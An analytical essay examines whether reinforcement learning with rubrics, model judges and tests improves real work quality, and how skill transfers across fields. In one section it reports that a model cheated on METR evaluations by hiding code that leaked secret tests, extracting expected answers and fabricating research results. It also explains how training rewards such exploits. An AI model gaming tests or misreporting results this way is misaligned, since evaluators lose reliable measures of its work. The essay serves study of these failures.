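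Most of the judge's mistakes were giving credit to answers that didn't fully meet a criterion. In 36% of these cases, the answer met only some parts of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had left unstated. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a passage on the right topic that didn't make the required claim. For example, an answer that says only that bicarbonate treatment carries risks might get credit for explaining the danger of overcorrection. Such a judge rewards confident but vague answers, because a sentence that mentions all the right topics can earn credit without making a specific claim.

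GPT-OSS-120B made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes. The panel rejected between 15% and 21% of the new credit in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

Even with the better judge, a higher score didn't mean better answers overall. In the medical run, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less factually correct, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

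The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to avoiding faults or being correct. A rubric writer can easily list facts that a good answer should mention, but nobody can list every way in which it might be misleading, bloated or off the point. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the inclusion criteria to 42.5%, while its performance on the other criteria fell slightly. The researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

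No doctor or scientist rated the answers during training, so the study only compares some models' ratings with those of others. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tracks two judges in a similar way, argues that a fixed bias can't make curves move in opposite directions, because it shifts a curve by a constant amount. That holds for a constant bias, but a judge that scores long answers lower will penalise a model more as its answers grow. Still, model judges are known to favour long answers, which makes the panel's preference for the shorter ones harder to dismiss. The result also casts some doubt on the HealthBench gains from rubric training, since HealthBench's own rubrics also mostly reward answers for what they include.

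### Tests that pass and code that nobody would merge

Programs that check work are harder to game than model judges, but they too can reward work that people would reject. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the results of software tests with the judgments of human reviewers in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, and the model passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then examined 15 of the model's patches (proposed changes to the code), including four that had passed, and judged that none could be added to its project without changes. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix them, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken.

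That was a tiny sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. In March, METR (2026) published a larger comparison in which four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing who or what had written them. As a check on their consistency, the maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the model patches that passed the tests. The gap between test scores and approval rates averaged 24 percentage points. It may also have grown over time, but that result depended on which models METR included.

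METR's results show that a model could get full reward from the tests and still have a lot to learn about writing acceptable code. METR compared finished models and didn't follow any of them through training, so the results don't show that RL caused the gap. METR also doesn't claim that the models are incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would usually get comments and revise the patch.

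Models did improve at some things the tests don't measure. Most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. METR's data don't show whether better graders, transfer or something else caused this difference, but the gap between test scores and the quality of the work depends on how a model is trained.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects may be too strict because developers wrote them to check one specific change rather than every valid solution.

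A more serious problem arises when a model attacks the test. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

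| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. After discarding the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but OpenAI also admits in its own system card to "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

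METR found this behaviour in an evaluation, but a training run with the same loopholes would reward it. If seven honest attempts at a problem fail and one dishonest attempt passes, GRPO gives the dishonest one an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. If most honest attempts succeed, a dishonest one that passes gets very little advantage. So loopholes do the most damage on very hard problems, which are also the ones a developer needs to improve a model beyond its current level.

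### What the defences achieve

The most obvious defence is a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. However, the judges without rubrics still preferred the untrained model in both fields. A stronger judge applies the rubric more accurately, but it still can't penalise faults the rubric doesn't mention.

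Some defences therefore change the rubric or how it is converted into a reward. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in rubrics before training starts. Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails an essential criterion, so the answer with the bicarbonate overdose would earn no credit for neat arithmetic. Their full method raised the average score on 15 visual benchmarks from 73.5 to as much as 78.2, compared with 77.4 for the best result from ordinary RLVR. They used the same benchmarks to choose the best checkpoint of each run, so 78.2 and 77.4 are probably both slightly too high. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to exploit any one criterion but doesn't supply missing criteria.

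*RubricArmor* describes ensembles, which combine several graders, as another common remedy. Like DeepSeek's repeated checks of each proof, they help only if the graders don't all miss the same faults, and the evidence on that isn't encouraging. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini made far more mistakes than GPT-OSS-120B, but that the two models made nearly the same mix of types of mistake.

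Stopping training early works well to avoid damage. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on moving too far from the starting model had much the same effect on true quality as stopping sooner. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training judge's score kept rising to the end or almost to the end in all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs. They found a useful warning sign in the model's own probabilities. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, and measuring it did not require the panel.

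But stopping early can't raise the peak. In the invented example, it keeps the model at 5.0 instead of letting it fall back to zero. If human level is 8, the developer needs a better grader to reach it.

Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of regularly replacing the grader with one trained on the model's latest outputs. If k graders each cover an equal share of the distance d, the formula gives an extra gain of βd ln k. With four graders in the example, true quality at d = 55 would be about 19 instead of zero. The calculation assumes that each new grader is as reliable on the improved model's outputs as the first was on the original model's, which the researchers didn't test. The best practical support comes from DeepSeekMath-V2, whose verifier kept learning from the prover's newest mistakes, though in a field where repeated checking can expose most errors.

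Human spot checks provide evidence from outside the system. DeepSeek's experts, for example, used them to check the automatic labels for proofs. A few checks can reveal a common problem. If 10% of answers have a new fault that a reader can recognise, a random sample of 30 will include at least one 96% of the time. If only one answer in 1,000 has the fault, the chance is 3%. Human verdicts are also noisy, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches their projects had accepted. So spot checks are better at showing that average quality has stopped rising than at catching a rare but serious failure.

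### Staying ahead of the model

All this evidence is compatible with a long period in which higher scores do mean better work. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Mahmoud and colleagues, larger models didn't exploit a fixed grader noticeably more than smaller ones did. But those models were too weak to do what GPT-5.6 Sol did, and Chen and colleagues observe that evaluation and supervision methods consistently lag behind the models they are meant to monitor.

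To stay ahead of the model, graders would have to judge its current work accurately, including the answers most likely to fool them. As the model's mistakes became subtler, each new grader would also have to get better at catching them. In the example, a grader with β = 0.25 can raise quality by 5.0 points before it needs replacing, compared with 3.1 points at β = 0.30 and 1.4 at β = 0.50. If models improve faster than their graders, each round of training could raise quality by less than the one before, and progress could level off below human level even if the developer always stopped in time.

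Finally, someone or something outside the training loop would have to keep finding faults that no rubric or test covers yet. Maintainers can do this for code, but it takes many hours of review. For a business plan, it would take experts who can spot weaknesses in plans that are better than their own, or results that arrive soon enough to correct the grader before the next round of training.

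## Whether skill carries over from verifiable tasks to others

A developer who can't build a good enough grader for business plans might train the model on other work and hope that its plans improve anyway. Premise 4 is that they will. Transfer is improvement at tasks a model wasn't trained on, caused by training on other tasks. People often benefit from it too. A physicist who moves into finance has plenty to learn, but already knows how to build and test a mathematical model.

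Three kinds of transfer matter here. Training a model on mathematics may improve its physics, a nearby subject where a program can also check the answers. Training it on ten-minute tasks may improve its performance on tasks that take a person a week. Training it on checkable work may improve its hard-to-verify work, such as the business plan. The forecast depends most on this last kind, but researchers know most about transfer to nearby subjects, because it is much easier to score.

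### Transfer between checkable subjects

A simple way to measure transfer is to divide what a model gains elsewhere by what it gains at home:

transfer ratio = average gain on untrained tasks / gain on trained tasks

A ratio of 1 means the model improved as much on tasks it hadn't practised as on those it had. A ratio of 0 means nothing carried over, and a negative ratio means training made the model worse at the tasks it hadn't practised.

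In the GURU experiment, reported in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has had pretraining but no training as a chatbot. They used GRPO to train copies of it on 3,000 examples from a single field, then tested each copy in six fields: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (working out what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. Training on mathematics raised scores by 17.0 points in mathematics, 2.6 in code, 5.2 in science, 1.5 in logic, 1.5 in simulation and 2.7 in tables. The average gain in the five fields other than mathematics was 2.7 points, so the transfer ratio is 2.7 / 17.0, or about 0.16.

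The ratio can mislead when the gain at home is small. Science training has a ratio of 1.3, but mainly because it added only 3.7 points to the science score, while adding 16.5 to mathematics. It helps to look at the same results from the receiving end, and ask how much of the benefit of practising a field a model could have got by practising a different one:

| Field | Gain from training on this field | Average gain from training on one other field | Second gain as a share of the first |
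|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 17.0 | 10.6 | 62% |
| Code | 9.3 | 4.2 | 45% |
| Science | 3.7 | 6.3 | 170% |
| Logic | 25.4 | 2.5 | 10% |
| Simulation | 8.0 | 1.5 | 19% |
| Tables | 23.2 | 4.3 | 18% |

The model improved a lot at mathematics, code and science whichever field it was trained on, but to improve in the other three fields it mostly needed training data from the field itself. Cheng and colleagues suggest the reason is that pretraining text contains far more mathematics, code and science than material from the other fields. On this view, the model already had the skill, and almost any RL brought it out. They didn't test this by varying the pretraining, but one result supports it. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the model trained on science scored 78.8%, while the one trained on mathematics scored 74.6%. Science questions are unlikely to teach mathematics better than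 mathematics problems do. Cheng and colleagues also cite work in which Qwen models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or known to be wrong.

The smallest gains may be due to chance. In most fields, each test used at most 200 problems, so the 1.5-point gain in simulation is about three more correct answers.

Transfer was also much weaker on hard problems than on easy ones, even within one subject, so easy benchmarks can overstate it. Training on logic puzzles raised the score on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming problems, by 10.3 points, nearly as much as the 11.5 from training on code. On the harder LiveCodeBench, logic training added 1.4 points and code training 7.8.

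Training on harder problems didn't fix this, and in one case made it worse. Cheng and colleagues compared training on all their mathematics data with training on a subset of mainly hard problems. The hard subset led to better mathematics results, including a score 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024. But on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the model scored 73.1% after training on the hard subset and 82.3% after training on all the data. It scored 72.6% before either kind of training. This is a little worrying for the forecast, since developers need hard problems to push a model past its current level.

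One doubt about GURU is that a base model gains a lot just from learning to answer in the expected way, which it can learn from any subject. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) removes this doubt by first training Qwen3-4B to imitate 14 million examples of good answers, so that it could already follow instructions and reason at length before RL began. The model then received 400 steps of RL on one field at a time. Mathematics training raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.7% to 58.5%, while science training raised it only to 53.8%. The paper attributes this to the questions depending more on logic and calculation than on knowledge of science.

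Scores rose by an average of 20.4 points in mathematics and 3.3 points across code, science, instruction-following and agent tasks, so the ratio is again 0.16. The two studies used different models and tests, so the exact match is luck, but this low ratio suggests that GURU's wasn't specific to an untrained base model.

Transfer can fail even between two ways of answering the same questions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Thinker*, trained two copies of a model on the same general-knowledge questions. One wrote out the answer in full, and the other gave the letter of the right option. When both later had to answer without seeing any options, the copy trained to write full answers got 51% right and the other got 41%.

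### From short tasks to long ones

Practice on short tasks could help with long ones by making fatal mistakes rarer. Suppose a long task consists of one-hour stretches, and a model has the same chance of getting through each without a fatal mistake. If it completes 12-hour tasks half the time, that chance is 0.5^(1/12), or about 94.4%. If practice on one-hour tasks raised it to 97.2%, an improvement of less than three percentage points, the model would complete 24-hour tasks half the time.

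Recent models' progress is at least consistent with this. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the company that makes Claude, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks two years later. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the training tasks were, so the improvement could have come from practising longer tasks directly.

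The calculation also assumes that a long task is a series of short ones. A week-long project includes work that no one-hour task contains, such as noticing days later that the original plan was wrong. *To Mix or To Merge* provides some evidence that this kind of difference matters. Its agent tasks required a model to call software tools, often over several turns. Training on mathematics raised the agent score from 50.1% to 50.3%, and training on code, science or instruction-following did no better than 50.6%. Training on agent tasks raised it to 59.1%. According to the paper, the other four fields involved no tool calls or back-and-forth, so training on them included nothing resembling the skill.

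However, training on all five fields together gave an agent score of 60.7%, and merging five separately trained models gave 61.4%, both slightly above the score from agent training alone. So the other fields helped a bit once the model had some agent practice to combine them with. This is close to Toner's guess that a modest set of examples in each new field would be enough if skill from elsewhere filled in the rest. Here, though, most of the improvement came from the agent examples, and the set wasn't small, with about 10,000 tasks.

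The paper also reports that training on all the fields together severely degraded the model's ability to verify the steps of a solution, even though the model maintained its scores. This conflicts with the expectation in premise 4 that a model will carry over the habit of checking its own work.

### From checkable work to open-ended work

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, come closest to testing what the forecast depends on. They trained small Llama and Qwen models to reason at length before responding to about 7,500 real requests from chatbot users, such as to plan meals or outline an essay. A reward model trained on human preferences scored the responses. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the resulting models with ones that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics.

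The central result counts against premise 4. Models trained on open-ended requests did better at conversation and creative writing than every mathematics-trained model in the main comparison. Bhaskar and colleagues report an advantage of 10 to 25 points, though the smallest gap in their results is 5 points.

Their tables also contain a more encouraging comparison, which they don't discuss. One of the mathematics-trained models, SimpleRL-Zoo, started from the same Qwen2.5-7B base model as one of theirs, and both went straight to RL without imitating any examples first:

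| Test | Base model | RL on mathematics | RL on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (−100 to 100) | −65.8 | 4.9 | 22.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.5 | 35.4 | 54.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 39.1 | 53.2 | 54.0 |

Training on mathematics produced between 62% and 95% of the gain from training on open-ended requests, depending on the test. On creative writing, its gain was almost as large. Taken at face value, this is a surprisingly large transfer from mathematics to writing.

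This result probably overstates how much skill carries over. A base model often fails to behave like a chatbot, which is why it scores −65.8 on a scale where zero means "about as good as GPT-4's answer". Any training that teaches it to answer requests will produce a huge improvement, but that happens only once, and every commercial model has already had it. Two groups also trained these models with different data and settings, and other language models graded the results. If training against a reward model taught Bhaskar and colleagues' version to please judges, as happened in the experiments on overoptimisation, the last column is too high and the share that transferred is even larger.

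A better-controlled experiment in the same paper uses the same reward model throughout and changes only the requests the model trains on. It starts with a Llama model that had already learned to chat and averaged 11.5 on the three conversation tests. Training on real conversations raised that average to 35.4. Training on a random sample from a broader collection, which contained a lot of mathematics and many attempts to trick the model into misbehaving, raised it to 25.5. Replacing much of the conversation practice with other material therefore cut the gain by about 40%.

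Omni-Thinker has the most direct evidence on what happens to a model that can already write. Li and colleagues began with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chatbot version of the same model, and ran RL separately on code, mathematics, general knowledge and creative writing. They then measured how training on each of the other tasks changed the performance on a given one:

backward transfer = score after training on other tasks − original score

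Coding gained 1.06% on average from training on something else, while creative writing lost 4.57%, the worst result of the four. (A caption in the paper reverses the signs, but the paper's definition and discussion agree with this reading.) The writing score is rough, because a language model assigned it by judging whether each piece beat one written by GPT-4 in 2023. Still, writing improved when Bhaskar and colleagues started with a base model and got worse when Li and colleagues started with a chatbot. Any training teaches a model to answer questions, but apparently not all training fixes dull or clumsy prose.

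This kind of forgetting is manageable. Li and colleagues trained a single model on all four tasks in sequence, starting with those that suffered least from other training: code, then mathematics, then general knowledge, then writing. This did 5.2% better on average than training on everything at once. The reverse order was worse in every field, especially the open-ended ones. Mathematics rose from 55.9% to 59.6% in the first order, but only to 58.2% in the reverse. Since the method still trains the model on writing, with a model as the judge, it limits the damage from checkable tasks but doesn't make them a substitute for practice at writing.

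### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

How much can transfer at all depends on what RL does to a model. In April 2025 Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that RL with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already reach. Their evidence was a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

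pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, but at k = 256 it is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all, if someone is willing to sort through its failed attempts. Cheng and colleagues summarise the finding as RL failing to improve pass@k when k was large.

A model can improve on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. Suppose a base model solves the easier of two test problems 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the easier one 95% of the time and never solves the harder one.

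| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 47.5% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Anyone who looks at single attempts will see the score triple. Anyone who allows 256 attempts will see half of the model's abilities disappear.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with GURU models that had trained on all six fields, and the results varied by task. On AIME 2024, the base model caught up with the 7-billion-parameter model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues had described, but the 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to the largest number of attempts. On Zebra puzzles, which involve working out who lives in which house from a list of clues, both sizes beat their base models at every number of attempts tried. The researchers think such puzzles are rarer in pretraining text, so there was less skill to bring out and more to learn. They also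 found that the curves moved when they changed how randomly the model picks its tokens, and they warn against treating pass@k as an exact boundary. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that unusually long RL training produced strategies that the base model didn't, even with extensive sampling.

So RL can add abilities, at least on tasks it trains on directly. This gives premise 4 little support, because the transfer in GURU was strongest in the fields where RL seems mainly to strengthen abilities the model already had. If this holds more generally, practice on checkable tasks should help with legal memos, since pretraining text includes a lot of legal writing, but less with managing research grants at Georgetown, which hardly anyone writes about.

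Sharpening, which makes a model's rare successes common, also matters more on hard-to-verify tasks than the debate suggests. If a model proves a theorem once in 256 attempts, a proof checker can pick out the correct proof, so the ability is useful even before RL. But if it writes one superb business plan in 256 attempts, someone has to read through the plans to find it. When work is hard to check, getting the model to succeed on most attempts is most of what it takes to make it useful.

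### Amodei's comparison with pretraining

The best argument for much broader transfer comes from the history of language models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made it in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, learned from a narrow set of literary text, which he remembers as fan fiction. Getting better at predicting that text didn't help much with other kinds. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it.

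He thinks RL is going through the same change. It started with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks. He says the new training environments are meant to add breadth. Anthropic doesn't aim to teach every skill in RL, just as no one tried to show a model every possible sentence in pretraining. He says Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks it can verify to tasks it can't, though he gave no figures.

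Patel wasn't convinced. He asked why companies are paying for environments that teach models to use Slack if models are about to pick up new skills by themselves, and why Amodei distinguishes between verifiable and unverifiable tasks when people get good at both. Amodei's reply about environments is reasonable, since a developer who wants breadth also has to buy many particular tasks. He partly conceded the point about verification, saying he still has some doubt about tasks like planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of CRISPR or writing a novel. In the scenario where he is wrong, models master every verifiable task and much of that skill carries over to unverifiable ones, but some of those remain out of reach.

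Neither of them mentioned that pretraining uses the same grader for every kind of text, which weakens the comparison. The next word of a novel is as easy to check as the next word of a physics paper, so GPT-2 could practise on everything, and it generalised to new cases that lay between things it had seen. With RL, a model can practise only on tasks where a grader works. If all its practice comes from checkable tasks, novels and research proposals lie outside the range of its training data. That would be closer to training GPT-1 on every kind of fiction and hoping it would learn physics, so GPT-2's success is much weaker evidence that the model would improve at novels and research proposals.

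Rubrics and model judges weaken this objection, since they let a developer include some legal memos and essays in training, even if the grades are poor. Real work also overlaps with checkable tasks. Writing a legal memo requires searching, comparing sources and noticing contradictions, and a developer can set checkable tasks for all three. Judging which argument is best is the skill least likely to carry over.

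GURU allows a small test of whether breadth helps. Training on all six fields at once did about as well in each field as training on that field alone. The fields didn't interfere with one another, but outside science the combination brought no sudden improvement. Cheng and colleagues also used two benchmarks from outside the six fields to test models trained on their full set of 92,000 examples. At 7 billion parameters, the broadly trained model scored 35.8 and 18.6, while a rival trained mostly on science and mathematics scored 39.6 and 19.8. At 32 billion, the broadly trained model tied with its best rival on one benchmark and led by 5.5 points on the other. Larger models may benefit more from broad training, but the comparison included no 32-billion version of the stronger of the small rivals.

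These experiments are tiny next to a frontier training run. Amodei is talking about far more than six fields, and GPT-2's generalisation would have been hard to predict from experiments on fan fiction. The scale effects Cheng and colleagues found also mostly support his view. But which fields helped which was very similar at 7 and 32 billion parameters, so making the model more than four times larger didn't make logic puzzles benefit from algebra. The small studies are best at ruling out the strong claim that RL on mathematics and code produces a general reasoning skill that works everywhere. They are poor evidence of how large the transfer ratio would be in a model trained on hundreds of fields. Scale AI's call to extend RL beyond easily verifiable fields also implies that training on the easily verifiable ones won't close the gaps by itself.

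### The dispute of June 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic claimed that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". The philosopher Toby Ord replied that hard-to-verify skills improve less and may level off at a lower point.

Anthropic's main evidence comes from its own staff's work with Claude. On the most open-ended programming tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded, and Anthropic notes that changes in what people ask for can shift the rate. The evidence on code quality is staff opinion. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by the time of the essay, though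 not everyone agreed.

Anthropic tested models' research judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude model that could see how the session had ended then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time. With 129 cases, each figure could be off by eight or nine points. The selection also favoured the models, because it included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

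It is hard to say whether two such measures follow "the same curve" as each other, let alone as the checkable ones. Anthropic's clearest checkable result comes from a test in which Claude makes a training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A speed-up is hard to compare with a success rate, because it has no fixed maximum and a success rate can't pass 100%. The two percentages can be roughly compared with each other by converting them to odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). The odds of success on open-ended programming tasks rose about ninefold in six months, from 0.35 to 3.2. The odds of choosing a better next step than the researcher rose by a factor of 1.7 in five months, from 1.04 to 1.78. Measured this way, Anthropic's own figures fit Ord's view that skills improve less where checking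 is harder. However, two measures are very few, and a different scale would change the size of the difference.

Ord's suggestion about levelling off is harder to test, because skills with different limits can look alike for a long time. In this invented example, two skills start at 5% and initially grow at nearly the same rate, but one has a ceiling of 100% and the other a ceiling of 60%:

| Period | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 60% |
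|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 28% | 24% |
| 3 | 51% | 39% |
| 4 | 74% | 50% |
| 6 | 95% | 58% |

For the first two periods, measurement error would hide the difference. Anthropic concedes that its curves may be S-shaped, and that the judgement separating a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing power and data. It considers this unlikely because it hasn't seen a curve bend yet. It also notes that models once failed at explaining jokes and working out what other people believe, and then learned to do both. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks models will never learn research judgement. But the lack of a bend so far is weak evidence, because the measure of judgement covers only a few models and the score is still 64% on cases picked to be easy to beat.

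Even if Anthropic is entirely right here, that wouldn't establish premise 4, because its figures show that hard-to-verify skills are improving but not why. The company may have trained Claude directly on open-ended programming, using rubrics or its engineers' corrections as the reward. If so, the improvement would be evidence for premise 2, that developers can grade such work, and the cost of adding each new field would remain.

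A laboratory could settle much of this by training one model on its usual mixture and another on the same mixture without any legal work, then having practising lawyers grade memos from both blind. The second model's gain over its starting point, divided by the first's, would be the share of the improvement that comes from transfer. Repeating this with 10, 100 and 1,000 training fields would test Amodei's comparison, since the share should rise as training gets broader if it holds. The lawyers would have to grade the best memos as carefully as the average ones, because in GURU, practice on logic looked almost as good as practice on code until the programming problems got hard.

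## Skills that are hard to practise in simulation

The less skill carries over between fields, the more fields a model has to practise in. Premise 5 is that developers can supply enough practice in all of them. They can easily do so for legal memos, since a thousand copies of a model can each write one about the same case in an afternoon. Jury trials are harder to practise, because only one copy can argue a given case before a given jury.

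### Why practice has to be repeatable

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued that current methods can train a model to do a task well only if the task is "grindable" as well as verifiable. A task is grindable if many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulator that always responds to the same actions in the same way. This is close to what Karpathy meant by "resettable" and "efficient". Programming is the standard example. A developer can ask a thousand agents to add a missing feature to a software project, each working in its own copy of the project.

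Patel's argument has four parts:

1. Models struggle to make much progress in a field unless developers can build a replayable way to practise it.
2. Nobody can build one for many valuable skills, such as starting a business, winning court cases, trading at a profit or running an election campaign. Attempts can take months or years, and nobody can rerun one with a single decision changed to see what mattered.
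3. A learner can therefore acquire these skills only from a small amount of messy experience, which takes high sample efficiency.
4. Language models have very low sample efficiency in training. Patel's rough figure is a millionth of a person's.

If all this is right, more RL of the current kind won't teach these skills directly. It might still teach them indirectly, if practice on enough other tasks gave models a general ability to learn new ones quickly. Patel calls that an open empirical question.

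The second part is hard to dispute. The figure in the fourth is very rough, because it depends on what counts as a person's training. A new lawyer has had a few years of law school, but also two decades of learning how people behave. Patel also sets a high standard when he asks what environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. The forecast only requires AI to match a competent campaign manager. But even competent campaign managers learn from a handful of campaigns, so the lower standard doesn't remove the problem.

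### Computer use as a test case

Patel's main evidence for the first part is that models have been slow to learn to use a computer as people do, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A grader can easily check whether an order went through or a tax return reached the tax office. If verifiability were enough, computer use should have improved about as fast as coding. Patel thinks it improved more slowly because it is awkward to practise. If a developer sent a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout, Amazon would block them. Developers therefore build copies of Gmail, Slack and other common applications, which so far has taken a lot of human work.

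But Patel mentions two other possible explanations. Pretraining data contains much less high-quality visual material than text. Video also fills the context window (the amount of material a model can process at once) much faster than text does. Poor vision also held agents back on the Remote Labor Index, where no bot detector blocked them.

Patel expects models to get much better at using computers once they can write faithful copies of complex applications to practise on. A lack of repeatable practice was probably the obstacle if they improve then, without any change in how they process images, but probably not if they improve when developers add more visual material to pretraining.

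People who train models still see having to work through a screen as a handicap. Patel interviewed Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), published in September. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese news report on the discussion by 张 (Zhang), O'Neill expected an AI that can work like a remote employee on month-long projects in about one year if the work has good programmatic interfaces, which let a model send commands directly to software, and in about two years if the model has to use a browser.

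That forecast fits Patel's account, but it fits the other explanations equally well, because a programmatic interface also lets the model work without looking at a screen. Computer use is therefore only weak evidence that practice has to be repeatable. The case is stronger for skills like running a business, because each attempt takes so long.

### How much one attempt can teach

A pass-or-fail grade carries very little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides, on average,

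H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail result never provides more than that, and it provides much less when failure is nearly certain:

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2,100 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88,000 |

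Each result may also follow a very long attempt. In the introduction to his podcast interview with Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo, Dwarkesh Patel notes that simple RL has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. AlphaGo avoided this problem by searching ahead at every move to find a better move it could learn from. This works in Go because the rules determine exactly what each move does to the board, whereas a campaign manager has no such rules for predicting how voters will react to a speech.

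One bit of feedback can improve a model more than you would expect from these numbers, if it measures the right thing. According to Zhang, Millidge thinks this is part of the reason RL has worked so well. Imitation trains a model to match every token of someone else's reasoning, including many that don't matter, whereas RL trains it only on whether the answer was right, which is what the developer cares about.

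For computer tasks, developers can also make up for the lack of information with more attempts. For example, 1,000 machines can make 100,000 attempts at a ten-minute coding task in about 17 hours, with each machine making 100 attempts.

Toby Ord contrasts this kind of task with running a café at a profit, which an AI might learn only after running 100,000 unprofitable ones. If each attempt takes a year and a company runs 1,000 cafés at a time, it will need 100 years. It could finish in a year by opening all 100,000 at once, but it would lose $5 billion if each café lost $50,000. Many of the cafés would also compete for customers, so their results would no longer show how each would have done alone. And if only one café in 1,000 succeeded, the pass-or-fail results of all 100,000 would provide about 1,140 bits of information, enough to store 143 characters of plain text.

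The calculation assumes that the AI learns only whether each café made a profit. A human owner learns far more. By the end of the first week, she may know that the queue is too long at eight o'clock and that nobody buys the soup. More detailed grades would recover little of this information, since even a score with 16 equally likely levels provides only 4 bits. The owner can work out what went wrong from what she saw, without a grade, and try something else on Monday. A model that could do this as well as she does wouldn't need 100,000 cafés either.

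### The Goodhart singularity

Reed (2026) makes a more radical argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*, that better sample efficiency wouldn't be enough because most of the data models would need doesn't exist yet. His main target is the idea that AI systems could automate AI research inside a data centre and soon become superhuman at everything. But if models can't get good at most jobs without data from the outside world, that is also a problem for reaching human level.

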